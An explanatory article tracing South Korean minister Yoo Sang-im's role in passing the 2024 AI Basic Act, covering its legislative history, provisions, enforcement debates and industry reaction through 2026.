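# Minister Yoo Sang-im's 2024 campaign to pass South Korea's AI Basic Act

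## Who was Yoo Sang-im, and what bill did he inherit?

Yoo Sang-im is a South Korean materials engineer who served as Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) from 16 August 2024 to 16 July 2025. In his first months in office he pressed the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, to pass a general law on artificial intelligence. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. English writers call it the AI Basic Act or the AI Framework Act. "Basic act" is the literal translation of the Korean title, but official translation guidelines prefer "framework act", according to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

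Yoo was a career academic who belonged to no political party. Born in 1959 in Yeongwol, Gangwon province, he earned his first degree from Seoul National University in 1982 and a doctorate from Iowa State University in 1992. He later returned to Seoul National University as a professor of materials engineering, working on superconductors and magnetic materials. President Yoon Suk Yeol picked him in July 2024 to replace Lee Jong-ho as minister. After his nomination, Yoo spoke of reforming the national research funding system. His inaugural speech covered AI but also promised leadership in semiconductors, advanced biotechnology and quantum technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *What is Minister Yusang-im's Mission at the Ministry of Science and ICT?*

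The science ministry had been working on an AI law for more than four years when Yoo took it over. The fullest account of that work is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), by the Seoul law professor Sangchul Park. According to Park, a government strategy of December 2019 first put such a law on the official agenda. The ministry gave the drafting to its National Information Society Agency and convened four successive task forces of lawyers, scholars and other specialists between 2020 and 2023 to help. AI policy fell to the half of the ministry that descends from the old telecommunications regulator, and Park argues that its officials wanted one law for all sectors because it would extend their authority. He is not neutral on that point, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European model and has criticised the Act ever since. His chronology rests on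 public documents and does not depend on his view of the officials' motives.

### How a bill becomes law in South Korea

The constitution allows both the government and members of the Assembly to propose bills. Park explains that ministries often prefer to have a member propose their draft, because a government bill needs a period of public notice and a regulatory impact assessment. Members proposed the AI law from the ministry's draft.

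A bill on AI goes first to the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the science committee), where a subcommittee examines it and may merge it with rival bills. If the full committee approves the bill, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee (the judiciary committee) reviews it, and then all Assembly members vote. The president then has 15 days to promulgate the law or veto it. A law takes effect 20 days after promulgation unless it sets another date, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the science committee's approval of the AI Basic Act to 26 November 2024, the judiciary committee's to 17 December and the final vote to 26 December. The act was promulgated on 21 January 2025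 and took effect a year later.

When Yoo took office, the opposition held a majority in the Assembly, as it had in the previous one, so none of President Yoon's ministers could pass a law with his party's votes alone. Asia Business Daily's *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate Lowest at 11.4%* describes how members of the previous Assembly repeatedly forced through contested bills, which died when Yoon vetoed them. Bills that did pass took 599 days on average.

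The AI bill was less partisan, but it had to compete for the science committee's attention with broadcasting, which the committee also oversees. Control of the public broadcasters is among the most bitterly disputed subjects in Korean politics. Park notes that eleven of the committee's twenty members were former journalists and only three had a background in science or technology.

### The bill before August 2024

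Accounts of the law's origins disagree about when the first bill appeared. They are dating different bills.

The OECD dates the first proposal in the Assembly to July 2020, and *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) also begins its account there. Neither names a bill, but the date is probably that of Lee Sang-min's proposal on AI research, industrial promotion and ethical responsibility.

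The second date is 2021, when Korea introduced the first comprehensive AI bill in the Asia-Pacific region, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. Jeong Pil-mo and other members proposed that bill, number 2111261, on 1 July 2021. Its title already paired the promotion of AI with a "foundation for trust", as the final Act's title does.

The third date, December 2022, comes from Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*. It matches a table of pending bills by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), which dates bill number 18726 to 7 December 2022. The table lists that bill under the title of the merged text, which did not exist until February 2023. The date must therefore belong to one of the bills that were merged, most likely Yoon Doo-hyun's bill on promoting the AI industry and securing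 trust in it.

On 14 February 2023, the subcommittee approved a single bill that merged seven earlier ones. *인공지능의 FATE(공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점*, Park So-young's 2023 briefing for the Assembly's research service, lists all seven with their sponsors. The merged bill already contained much of what later became law. It provided for a basic plan every three years and a national AI committee, as Asia Business Daily's *Farewell 21st National Assembly... K-Chips and AI Bills Also Disappear* reported when the bill lapsed. It also gave a legal basis to principles of AI ethics.

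The merged bill declared a principle of "allow first, regulate later," which was later dropped. Under this principle, companies could develop AI and put services on the market, and the state would step in only once a problem arose. The December 2022 bill had combined the principle with some duties for AI in "high-risk" areas, where companies would have to warn users in advance and take steps to make their systems trustworthy. Civic groups thought this far too weak, and in March 2023 they held a press conference to demand that the science committee re-examine the whole text. That August, the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended that the Assembly delete the principle and add an assessment of effects on human rights.

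The bill went no further. Park attributes its failure to these objections, while the Future of Privacy Forum points to uncertainty around the April 2024 general election. The election alone cannot explain the delay, because the subcommittee had approved the text fourteen months earlier, but it used up the time in which the parties might have settled the dispute.

Yoo's predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, tried to rescue the bill in the last weeks of the Assembly's term. On 16 April 2024 the ministry convened a new panel of 20 legal and industry experts in Seoul to discuss the EU's AI Act and Korea's own plans. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reports that participants wanted the bill passed within the session to end uncertainty about investment, though its headline presents the appeal as the ministry's. Some participants added that Korea needs different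 rules from Europe because it has an AI industry of its own. On 8 May Lee warned more bluntly that the opportunity would be lost if the Assembly did not act that month. The term ended on 29 May and the bill lapsed. Only one of its seven sponsors, Min Hyung-bae, won a seat in the new Assembly.

Strictly speaking, Yoo did not inherit a bill. His ministry had a familiar draft, members of the new Assembly were again proposing AI bills, and it was clear what had blocked the last attempt. By 28 October 2024 members had introduced eleven bills, and Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*, a survey by another Seoul law firm, found that they differed little in basic structure from those of the previous Assembly. The new Assembly dropped "allow first, regulate later" during its review. In judging Yoo's campaign, it matters that most of the text was older than his appointment and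 that the concession that removed the main objection was up to legislators.

### What the Act contains

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, describes the Act as a national strategy, an industrial policy and a set of regulations in one statute. Article 1 shows the same mixture, since the law's stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness.

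Under Article 6, the science minister draws up a master plan for AI every three years with other ministries. Article 7 provides for a National AI Committee, chaired by the president and with a majority of private-sector members. Yoon's government had already launched this committee in September 2024, so the Act gave it a legal basis. Article 12 did the same for the AI Safety Institute. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) English text of the amended law, the committee appears as the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

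Articles 13 to 26 mainly support industry. They cover research and technical standards, training data, help for small companies and start-ups, recruitment of specialists, regional AI clusters and data centres. In Park's reading, more provisions promote AI than regulate it.

The regulatory duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning both those who develop AI and those who build products or services on AI that others have developed. Under Article 4, the law also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, but it exempts AI used solely for national defence or security. The heaviest duties concern high-impact AI, which Article 2 defines as systems that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in one of its listed areas. These include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities,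 transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, decisions by public bodies and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add areas by enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in the Act's details.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Providers of high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. Providers of generative AI must also label its output, and anyone providing realistic synthetic sound, images or video must make its origin clear |
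| 32 | Operators of systems trained with more computing power than the decree's threshold | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for accidents and report the results to the minister |
| 33 | All AI business operators | Check beforehand whether a system is high-impact, with the option of asking the ministry to confirm |
| 34 | Providers of high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, keep humans in oversight and retain records |
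| 35 | Providers of high-impact AI | Make an effort to assess effects on basic rights in advance |
| 36 | Foreign companies above a certain size | Appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to the ministry |

Article 35 is deliberately soft. Companies need only "endeavor" to carry out the assessment. But public bodies must give priority to assessed products, which gives suppliers who want government contracts a reason to do it. The enforcement decree later set the company size at which Article 36 applies. The US International Trade Administration lists the thresholds as 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea.

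The maximum fine under Article 43 is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects its risk management under Article 34 can therefore be fined for it only if the ministry investigates under Article 40 and issues an order, and the company then fails to comply.

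### The European comparison and the claim to be second

The Korean law is a lighter version of its obvious model, the EU's AI Act. Both impose more duties where the risk is greater, but the EU sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans the uses in the top one, whereas the Korean Act bans none. The EU also gives separate duties to the company that provides a system and the organisation that deploys it, while the Korean Act addresses most duties to business operators in general. Park's main complaint is about who benefits. In automated hiring, European law protects the job applicant, but most of the Korean duties are owed to the "user", which the ministry interprets as the company doing the hiring. European fines are also far larger, with a maximum of 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

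Lawyers usually call South Korea the second jurisdiction to pass a comprehensive AI law because the EU adopted its own in June 2024, six months before the vote in Seoul. Shin & Kim counts this way, as does Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. Lee calls Korea the first nation to do so, which holds only because the EU is not a nation. The OECD's entry calls Korea the "second country" but names two predecessors, the EU's Act and a 2023 American executive order, which was not legislation. Park's survey of general AI laws complicates all these counts by including a Peruvian statute of July 2023, although its implementing rules took effect only on 22 January 2026, the same day as the Korean Act. Park instead describes Korea as the first to bring such a law fully into operation, because the EU is applying its Act in stages.

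## What did Yoo do to get the bill passed by the end of 2024, and did it matter?

Yoo backed the AI law before he took office, promised it in his inaugural speech and appealed for it again in December, after martial law had stalled it. In the months between, members of the Assembly wrote the text and agreed on it. The government as a whole and the prime minister put more public pressure on them during that time than Yoo did.

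### A pledge without a date

Yoo's support for the bill is on record from 31 July, when the MLex reporter Choonsik Yoo (2024) published *South Korean science-minister nominee supports soft approach in AI policy*. MLex is a news service on regulation. The article reported that the nominee favoured a law that put innovation ahead of detailed rules, and that he wanted the science ministry to keep its lead in AI policy. He had to face a confirmation hearing in the Assembly, but the president could appoint him without the Assembly's approval.

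At that hearing, on 8 August, he seemed to know little of the bill's history. Jo In-cheol, a member of the opposition Democratic Party who had introduced an AI bill of his own, asked whether he was aware that an AI Basic Act focused on promotion had passed the committee. Yoo said he was not, and added that the matter needed careful consideration, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Urgency of AI and Advanced Bio"*. But Jo's question, at least in its English translation, was inaccurate, because only a subcommittee had approved the old bill, and Yoo had already said in written answers that the law was necessary. Still, he does not seem to have arrived with the bill as his own cause.

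Eight days later he took office. In his inaugural speech he promised to enact the AI Basic Act and work through the new National AI Committee to build up the AI industry and cooperation with private companies. Asia Business Daily's account of the speech includes no deadline.

On 26 September, the science ministry released a statement on behalf of all ministries that included the government's aim of getting the law through the opposition-controlled Assembly by the end of the year, according to MLex's *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024). That morning, Yoo presented the direction of the national AI strategy at the AI committee's first meeting, which President Yoon chaired, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). Yoo very likely supported the deadline,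 since his own ministry published it, but in the reports of his own appeals he asks for speed and names no date.

Yoo's best-known phrase from that autumn came on 18 October, when he described the next one to two years as a "golden time" that would decide whether South Korea became a leading country in AI and digital technology. He was speaking at a meeting of the government's Information and Communication Strategy Committee on cloud computing and the planned AI Safety Institute, and the Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* does not tie the remark to the Act. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo made a plainer appeal on 23 October, when he told a conference in Seoul that the government would work closely with the Assembly to pass the law promptly, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korean PM vows to enact law for AI industry* (2024).

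### The parties agree

The science committee had held a public hearing on 24 September. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* describes it as the first significant discussion of AI legislation since the new Assembly convened. Members had ten bills to consider. The ruling People Power Party stressed support for industry and the Democratic Party stressed safety, though both wanted a law.

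Most of the advice at the hearing was to keep the law short. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, proposed a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could amend as public debate went on. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the law to contain only principles that apply in every sector, with separate rules for each field. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic watchdog group, argued that the law would fail without effective enforcement. Choi Min-hee, the Democrat who chaired the committee, urged members to combine their bills into one.

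On 13 November the policy chiefs of the two main parties agreed on the AI Basic Act. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* presents this as part of the end of a stalemate. The subcommittee approved a text merged from 19 bills on 21 November, and the full science committee approved it on 26 November. Choonsik Yoo (2024) reported in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* that the committee's vote was unanimous and judged the bill highly likely to become law before the end of the year.

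The Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act* gave 28 November as the earliest date for the full Assembly's vote. The judiciary committee still had to review the bill, and did not approve it until 17 December. The bill missed the 28 November date five days before martial law, so the crisis cannot account for the whole delay.

### Martial law and the final votes

President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December and lifted it within hours. The Assembly turned to impeaching him, and the AI bill stalled, so it was no longer certain to pass that year.

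Yoo made his most direct appeal on 11 December, to reporters at a science forum in Seoul. He told them the country needed the law quickly and asked for their support, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024). He also sounded confident, saying the procedure was almost complete and the judiciary committee was the main step left. He had little to bargain with, because he served a president whom the Assembly was about to remove from power.

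The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office and made Han acting president. Three days later the judiciary committee took up the bill, and Yoo answered members' questions. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that the committee agreed on prompt enactment but had objections to parts of the text. Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, questioned the exemption for defence and national security. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the ministry's power to investigate companies, which had not been in the original bills. Yoo told Kim, much as experts had advised in September, that the bill should go ahead as a basic law and that later legislation could deal with matters that needed their own rules.

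A disagreement inside the government also became public when a culture ministry official asked the committee to add a copyright clause requiring companies to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun, another Democrat, called this unacceptable and unnecessary, because the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. Yoo told the committee that Han had settled the question that morning and that the official had apparently bypassed her superiors. The committee approved the bill before noon.

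This meeting is the best evidence that Yoo had some effect on the timetable. With two weeks of the year left, a dispute over amendments could have pushed the final vote into 2025, and he gave members a reason to postpone their objections. He had help from an opposition member, who argued against the copyright clause, and from Han, who by Yoo's own account had dealt with the culture ministry.

At an awards ceremony for AI companies on 19 December, Yoo promised to do his utmost to get the law enacted and in force promptly. He said it would balance industry growth with building trust, as the Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yusangim* (2024) reported. By then only the full Assembly's vote remained, and the Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* gave 30 December as the expected date. At a press briefing on 23 December, Yoo was already discussing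 how he would apply the law.

The vote took place on the afternoon of 26 December, four days earlier than expected. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted for the bill, one voted against it and three abstained, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. In the ministry's statement that day, Yoo called the vote a beginning and promised to move quickly on the detailed rules.

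### Was the deliberation hasty?

The complaint that the Assembly had rushed the bill began in November, before martial law. The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported on 25 November that members of the two parties had discussed the AI bill only once, on 3 September, before the subcommittee approved it. The subcommittee's meeting on 21 November lasted five hours and also covered two other bills. At that meeting the ministry added Article 40, which gives the minister power to investigate companies, and members reportedly passed it with little discussion. Some people on the committee had not expected the bill to go through that day.

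The committee's other business had left little time to prepare. From 18 to 20 November it held a confirmation hearing for the nominee to run KBS, the public broadcaster, and some members' staff then worked overnight to get ready for the subcommittee. One of them complained that broadcasting disputes regularly pushed policy aside.

PSPD protested on 22 November. It doubted that one or two closed-door reviews had been enough, and it called the lack of penalties for prohibited AI an abdication of the Assembly's responsibility.

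The count of one discussion probably excludes the public hearing of 24 September because members questioned experts there rather than debating the bills among themselves. Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital-rights group Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, writes in an article for APC, an international association of such groups, that the Act went through two subcommittee meetings. The figures agree if the discussion of 3 September was the first of these meetings and the approval on 21 November was the second.

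In its release on the day of the final vote, however, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) claimed a long debate, with more than four years of collecting opinions since the first bill of July 2020. The subject had been before the Assembly for that long, but the critics dispute how much debate took place. PSPD maintained that the previous Assembly had managed only a few rounds of questions and answers. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, cite the minutes of the February 2023 subcommittee as evidence that it, too, approved its bill without substantial debate on the main issues. These groups opposed both texts, so they had a reason to fault the procedure, but the ministry's figure measures elapsed time and does not show how much debate took place.

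The number of bills supports the critics. In a joint opinion of 31 October on the eleven bills then pending, PSPD and three other groups saw no need to rush through a law that would do little to control high-risk AI. Three weeks later the subcommittee merged nineteen bills. Members had probably introduced most of the other eight in the meantime, which would have left outsiders only days or weeks to read them.

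The Asia Business Daily contrasted this with the EU, whose AI Act took about three years from the first proposal in April 2021. The EU took less time than Korea, but it spent those years on a single published proposal, which the European Parliament amended as new issues such as ChatGPT arose. The three EU institutions negotiated over it for six months before they reached a political agreement. The Korean public never had a comparable period with the final text. The complaint that the bill was rushed is therefore strongest for what was new in November 2024, above all Article 40, and weaker for the provisions that companies, officials and civic groups had been arguing about since 2023.

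Oh writes that the critics in civic groups also wanted a law soon, because employers and public bodies were already using AI without any rules. The groups had asked the Assembly to set up a special committee on AI so that members from other fields could examine the bills too.

### How much of this was Yoo's doing?

Yoo asked for the law, and the Assembly passed it within the government's deadline. The reports from those months do not attribute any party's decision to his appeals, and the order of events suggests he probably did not have much influence. When he made his most direct appeal, the policy chiefs had agreed four weeks earlier and the science committee had already voted unanimously.

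A bill repealing a 2014 law that regulated mobile phone subsidies passed the subcommittee, the science committee, the judiciary committee and the full Assembly on the same four days as the AI bill. Yoo's appeals for the AI law cannot explain the repeal's timing. The Assembly's calendar and the parties' wish to show results on measures with broad support more probably determined the timing of both bills. The comparison is imperfect, because the government also favoured the repeal and the same committee handled it.

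The opposition had its own reasons to want the AI law. Opposition members had sponsored twelve of the nineteen merged bills, ruling-party members had sponsored five, and two were joint, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). After the vote, Jo In-cheol, who had questioned Yoo in August, presented the Act as the first bill he had proposed, the Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* reported. Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee from a smaller opposition party, supplied the term "high-impact AI". In the Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee explained that "impact" was meant to draw attention to people AI affects even though they don't use it, such as a celebrity whose voice a company uses to train a model.

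Companies also wanted the law, as long as it stayed general. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI start-up FortyTwoMaru, supported passing the Act quickly and settling questions such as copyright later. Another industry figure said there was little disagreement because the Act contained only basic provisions, and warned that companies would object if strict rules followed. Industry's influence on the content is easier to document than Yoo's. Members left out a list of prohibited uses because companies feared excessive regulation.

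Yoo's ministry mattered more than his speeches did. Chang and colleagues, who are not sympathetic to the ministry, write that it effectively led the content of the bill in the previous Assembly. They regard the bill that Jung Jeom-sik sponsored in the new Assembly, which every People Power Party member signed, as the government's own. They also report that the ministry had agreed to remove "allow first, regulate later" before the old Assembly's term ended. Only two of the bills pending in October 2024 still contained the principle. The ministry therefore began the concession under Yoo's predecessor, and legislators completed it.

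Kang Do-hyun was already vice minister in April 2024, when the ministry was pressing the previous Assembly to act, and he was the one who answered members' questions at the September hearing. A different minister would have inherited the same officials, the same draft and much the same majority. Yoo can reasonably be credited with some help in keeping the bill on schedule in December. If the judiciary committee had held it back on the 17th, the law would have missed the government's deadline, but with support this broad it would probably have passed early in 2025.

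## How did he argue that the law would help industry, and did the promise of light regulation hold?

Yoo argued that a general AI law would bring investment because companies would know the rules. He also said that Korea had only a year or two to catch up with the leaders, and that a moderate law could become a standard for other countries. He repeatedly promised light regulation. The government has kept that promise so far, mostly by postponing enforcement, but companies still complain that they can't tell what the law requires.

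### Would the law bring investment?

When the Assembly passed the Act, Yoo called it a milestone that would reduce uncertainty for companies and stimulate large-scale public and private investment, IAPP reported. His argument holds only if companies had been holding back investment because they did not know what rules were coming, and if the Act made those rules clear.

The first condition is plausible, since participants in the ministry's April 2024 panel had made the same complaint. The second is doubtful because the Act left many details to the enforcement decree and ministry notices. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer at the consultancy VeraSafe, told IAPP that many of the Act's requirements would not take shape immediately.

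They had not fully taken shape by late 2026. The science ministry's support desk for companies had received 461 online queries by September. Of these, 212 were about the duties to notify users and label AI output, and 117 were about whether a system counts as high-impact AI, according to Cho Byeo-ri (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Queries are normal in a new law's first year, but some of the open questions are hard for lawyers too.

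Kang Ji-won, a lawyer who spoke at a Seoul seminar in November, gave the example of a financial company that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The Act regulates businesses that "provide" AI. This company provides loans and keeps the AI in-house, so it could argue that the Act does not apply and that it need not tell applicants about the AI, even though the Act lists lending as a high-impact area. Kang did not endorse that reading and wanted the law to rule it out (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

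Assembly members also keep proposing changes to the Act, so a company planning an investment has to guess which will pass. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (An Se-jun, 2026). One would let the state designate and supervise AI models that threaten national security. Another would count AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact, and a third would drop the labelling duty where AI only generates a background or corrects colours.

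The Act is only part of the legislation that companies must follow. Members of the current Assembly proposed 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years (Park Jong-jin, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). On 6 November the presidential AI committee responded with a framework under which ministries should consider amending the Act or other existing laws before they write new ones. One of its stated aims is to make the rules more predictable for business, which Yoo had said the Act would do.

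Public investment did rise, with the government's AI budget growing from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026, according to ITIF. But the next government decided on that increase and could probably have done so without the Act. Any effect on private investment would be hard to separate from the worldwide boom in AI.

### One or two years to catch up

In October 2024, Yoo said Korea had a "golden time" of one to two years to become a leading country in AI. His best evidence of a gap came at a science committee hearing on 25 February 2025, where his ministry cited a March 2024 survey by a state technology planning agency. The survey put China 0.9 years behind the United States, Europe 1.0, Korea 1.3 and Japan 1.5, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Yoo told the committee that Korean companies were developing their own models but that the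 country trailed both the United States and Europe.

The 1.3-year lag in the survey does not show that the chance to catch up disappears after two years, because a country can stay that far behind for a long time. The ranking also does not suggest that a general AI law makes much difference. The US led without one, while Japan, which also had none, was behind Korea.

Yoo seems to have thought that computing power was at least as urgent. On 7 April 2025, days after President Yoon was removed from office, he urged the parties to pass a supplementary budget for GPUs, the processors that AI developers need, and warned that Korea could otherwise fall further behind (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *South Korea's AI decrees to have minimum regulations, minister reaffirms*).

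The argument that Korea had little time also gave companies a reason to say that the support should start at once and the regulation should wait, as they did at the February hearing.

### A Korean standard for the world

At a press briefing on 23 December 2024, three days before the final vote, Yoo said he hoped the Act and its detailed rules would become a global standard. The United States and Japan had no such law yet, and he thought Korea could become first in the world in AI law if its rules were neither excessive nor insufficient, as the Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT* reported.

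A national law becomes a global standard if other governments copy it, or if multinational companies find it easier to follow the same law everywhere. Companies have sometimes done this with EU laws because they want access to the EU market. Korea's market is much smaller, so it could more realistically hope that other governments would copy its law.

The clearest praise has come from Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, which in October 2026 called the Act a reference case for global regulation. Sim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, connects this assessment to the government's decision to spend the first year on guidance instead of punishment. The praise is weak evidence because a large supplier has an obvious interest in mild enforcement. ITIF thinks other countries could learn from the Act's support for industry but considers the regulatory part a mistake.

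The EU has meanwhile postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027. Its requirements to disclose and label AI took effect on schedule in August 2026, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. The delay brings European practice closer to Korea's but does not mean the EU was following Korea.

### Article 40 and the minister's word

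Article 40, on fact-finding investigations, was the provision least consistent with light regulation. It lets the ministry investigate when it finds or suspects a violation of the Act, or when someone reports one. Officials can then enter a company's premises and inspect its books and documents.

When the ministry added Article 40 on the day of the subcommittee's vote, it told members that the power was for problems such as deepfake crimes, according to the Asia Business Daily. Korea was then in the middle of a seven-month crackdown on sexually explicit deepfakes. But deepfakes justify only a small part of the power. Officials could use it to check whether a company had labelled its synthetic videos, and they could also use it for any other suspected violation of the Act. The Act's duties fall on businesses, whereas many of the people who make abusive deepfakes are private individuals.

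An aide to one committee member, who spoke anonymously, complained that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted. The aide thought this contradicted the law's purpose of promoting the industry. In the judiciary committee, Park Jun-tae objected to how the power had been added to the bill rather than to its scope.

Companies worried most about complaints, because a competitor could file a false report to trigger an inspection. On 23 December Yoo answered that honest reports were necessary but that many reports were malicious. He said that investigating every report could seriously damage businesses, and that the ministry would not do so.

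Yoo's assurance described how he meant to use the power but did not limit the power itself. If the Act had required, for example, some evidence of a violation before an inspection, a company could have asked a court to enforce that condition, and it would have bound every later minister. Yoo left office seven months after giving the assurance. He also did not explain how officials would recognise a malicious complaint without first looking into it.

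ITIF later proposed the kind of limits the assurance lacked. It wanted the enforcement decree to specify what information officials may demand, from whom and for what purpose. Officials could ask only for what they need to check compliance, and would have to keep it confidential.

However, restricting Article 40 weakens the law's risk-management duties. Fines for poor risk management depend on an investigation, so the harder it is to start one, the less those duties protect people.

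### The dispute over training data

Industry also benefited from the defeat of the culture ministry's copyright clause on 17 December. The clause would have required companies only to list their training data, not to hand it over.

Yoo's reply to the committee addressed whether the official had the authority to raise the matter, but not whether disclosure was a good idea. Kim Hyun argued that the Act defers to other laws, but this helps writers or musicians only if another law requires disclosure. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) points out in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* that the Act does require providers of high-impact AI to plan how they will explain an overview of their training data. That duty does not cover ordinary image or music generators.

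Later changes have addressed companies' access to data. An October 2026 amendment requires datasets built in government projects to be available through the state's AI Hub platform, according to the news agency Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026). A bill introduced that June would go further and state in law that companies may train AI on non-personal data.

### How the promise became a grace period

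At the February 2025 hearing, Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked for the provisions that support industry to take effect first and for the regulatory ones to have a grace period of two to three years, arguing that Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full. He acknowledged the ministry's promise to use Article 40 as little as possible but still asked it to protect companies' rights. He also wanted more exemptions from labelling. Choi Kyung-jin, the law professor who had advised the Assembly in September 2024, said the problem was uncertain terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact".

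Yoo repeated in April that the enforcement decree would keep regulation to a minimum. His successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, the former head of LG's AI research institute, went further. He said at his confirmation hearing on 14 July that he supported revising the Act to suspend its fines before they took effect, according to Choonsik Yoo (2025), in *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*. Lee Jae-myung, a new president from the other main party, had nominated Bae, so light regulation did not depend on Yoo or his government. This helps explain why the promise continued after Yoo left office.

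A revision like the one Bae supported would have put the promise into law. The Assembly did amend the Act on 30 December 2025, in a text that merged nine bills, as MLex reported in *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). But the changes that the news site Digital Today lists aim to promote AI and widen access to it, and none changes the fines or Article 40. For example, public bodies must give priority consideration to AI products when buying goods and services, and the officials responsible are not liable to their institutions for resulting losses unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

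The ministry instead postponed enforcement on its own authority. It presented draft rules on 8 September 2025, after 74 meetings with a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts. Under the draft, a company that meets a similar duty under another law also satisfies the Act. Companies need not notify users or label output where the use of AI is obvious, or where they use it only internally. The exemption for internal use could widen the gap that Kang described in loan screening. In the draft, the ministry also promised a period of guidance before any fines but did not set its length, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

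The government later set the grace period at one year or more from January 2026. According to Lee Keun-woo, it covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines. Yoo had spoken only of malicious complaints, so companies have more protection during this period than he offered. Lee warns that their duties under the law still apply. A company must still check whether its AI is high-impact, and should keep a record of its reasoning even if it concludes that it isn't.

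In a survey of 101 AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, a support organisation for Korean start-ups, 98 percent were not ready for the Act. The survey is better evidence of poor preparation than of heavy regulation, because it does not show how many of these companies have serious duties under the Act or what compliance would cost. The sample is also small, and "not ready" can describe a company that has never read the law as well as one that is waiting for the ministry's final rules.

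ITIF argues that the law's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include ordinary software, such as a statistical model in a spreadsheet. In its view, labels are technically fragile and do not prevent the harms that legislators worry about, and the duties for high-impact AI produce paperwork without making companies more accountable. It proposes that each ministry set measurable targets for AI in its own field. The objection to reporting duties is reasonable, but the proposal depends on ministries agreeing on how to measure fairness in hiring or safety in medicine, which is also difficult.

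### What companies wanted by late 2026

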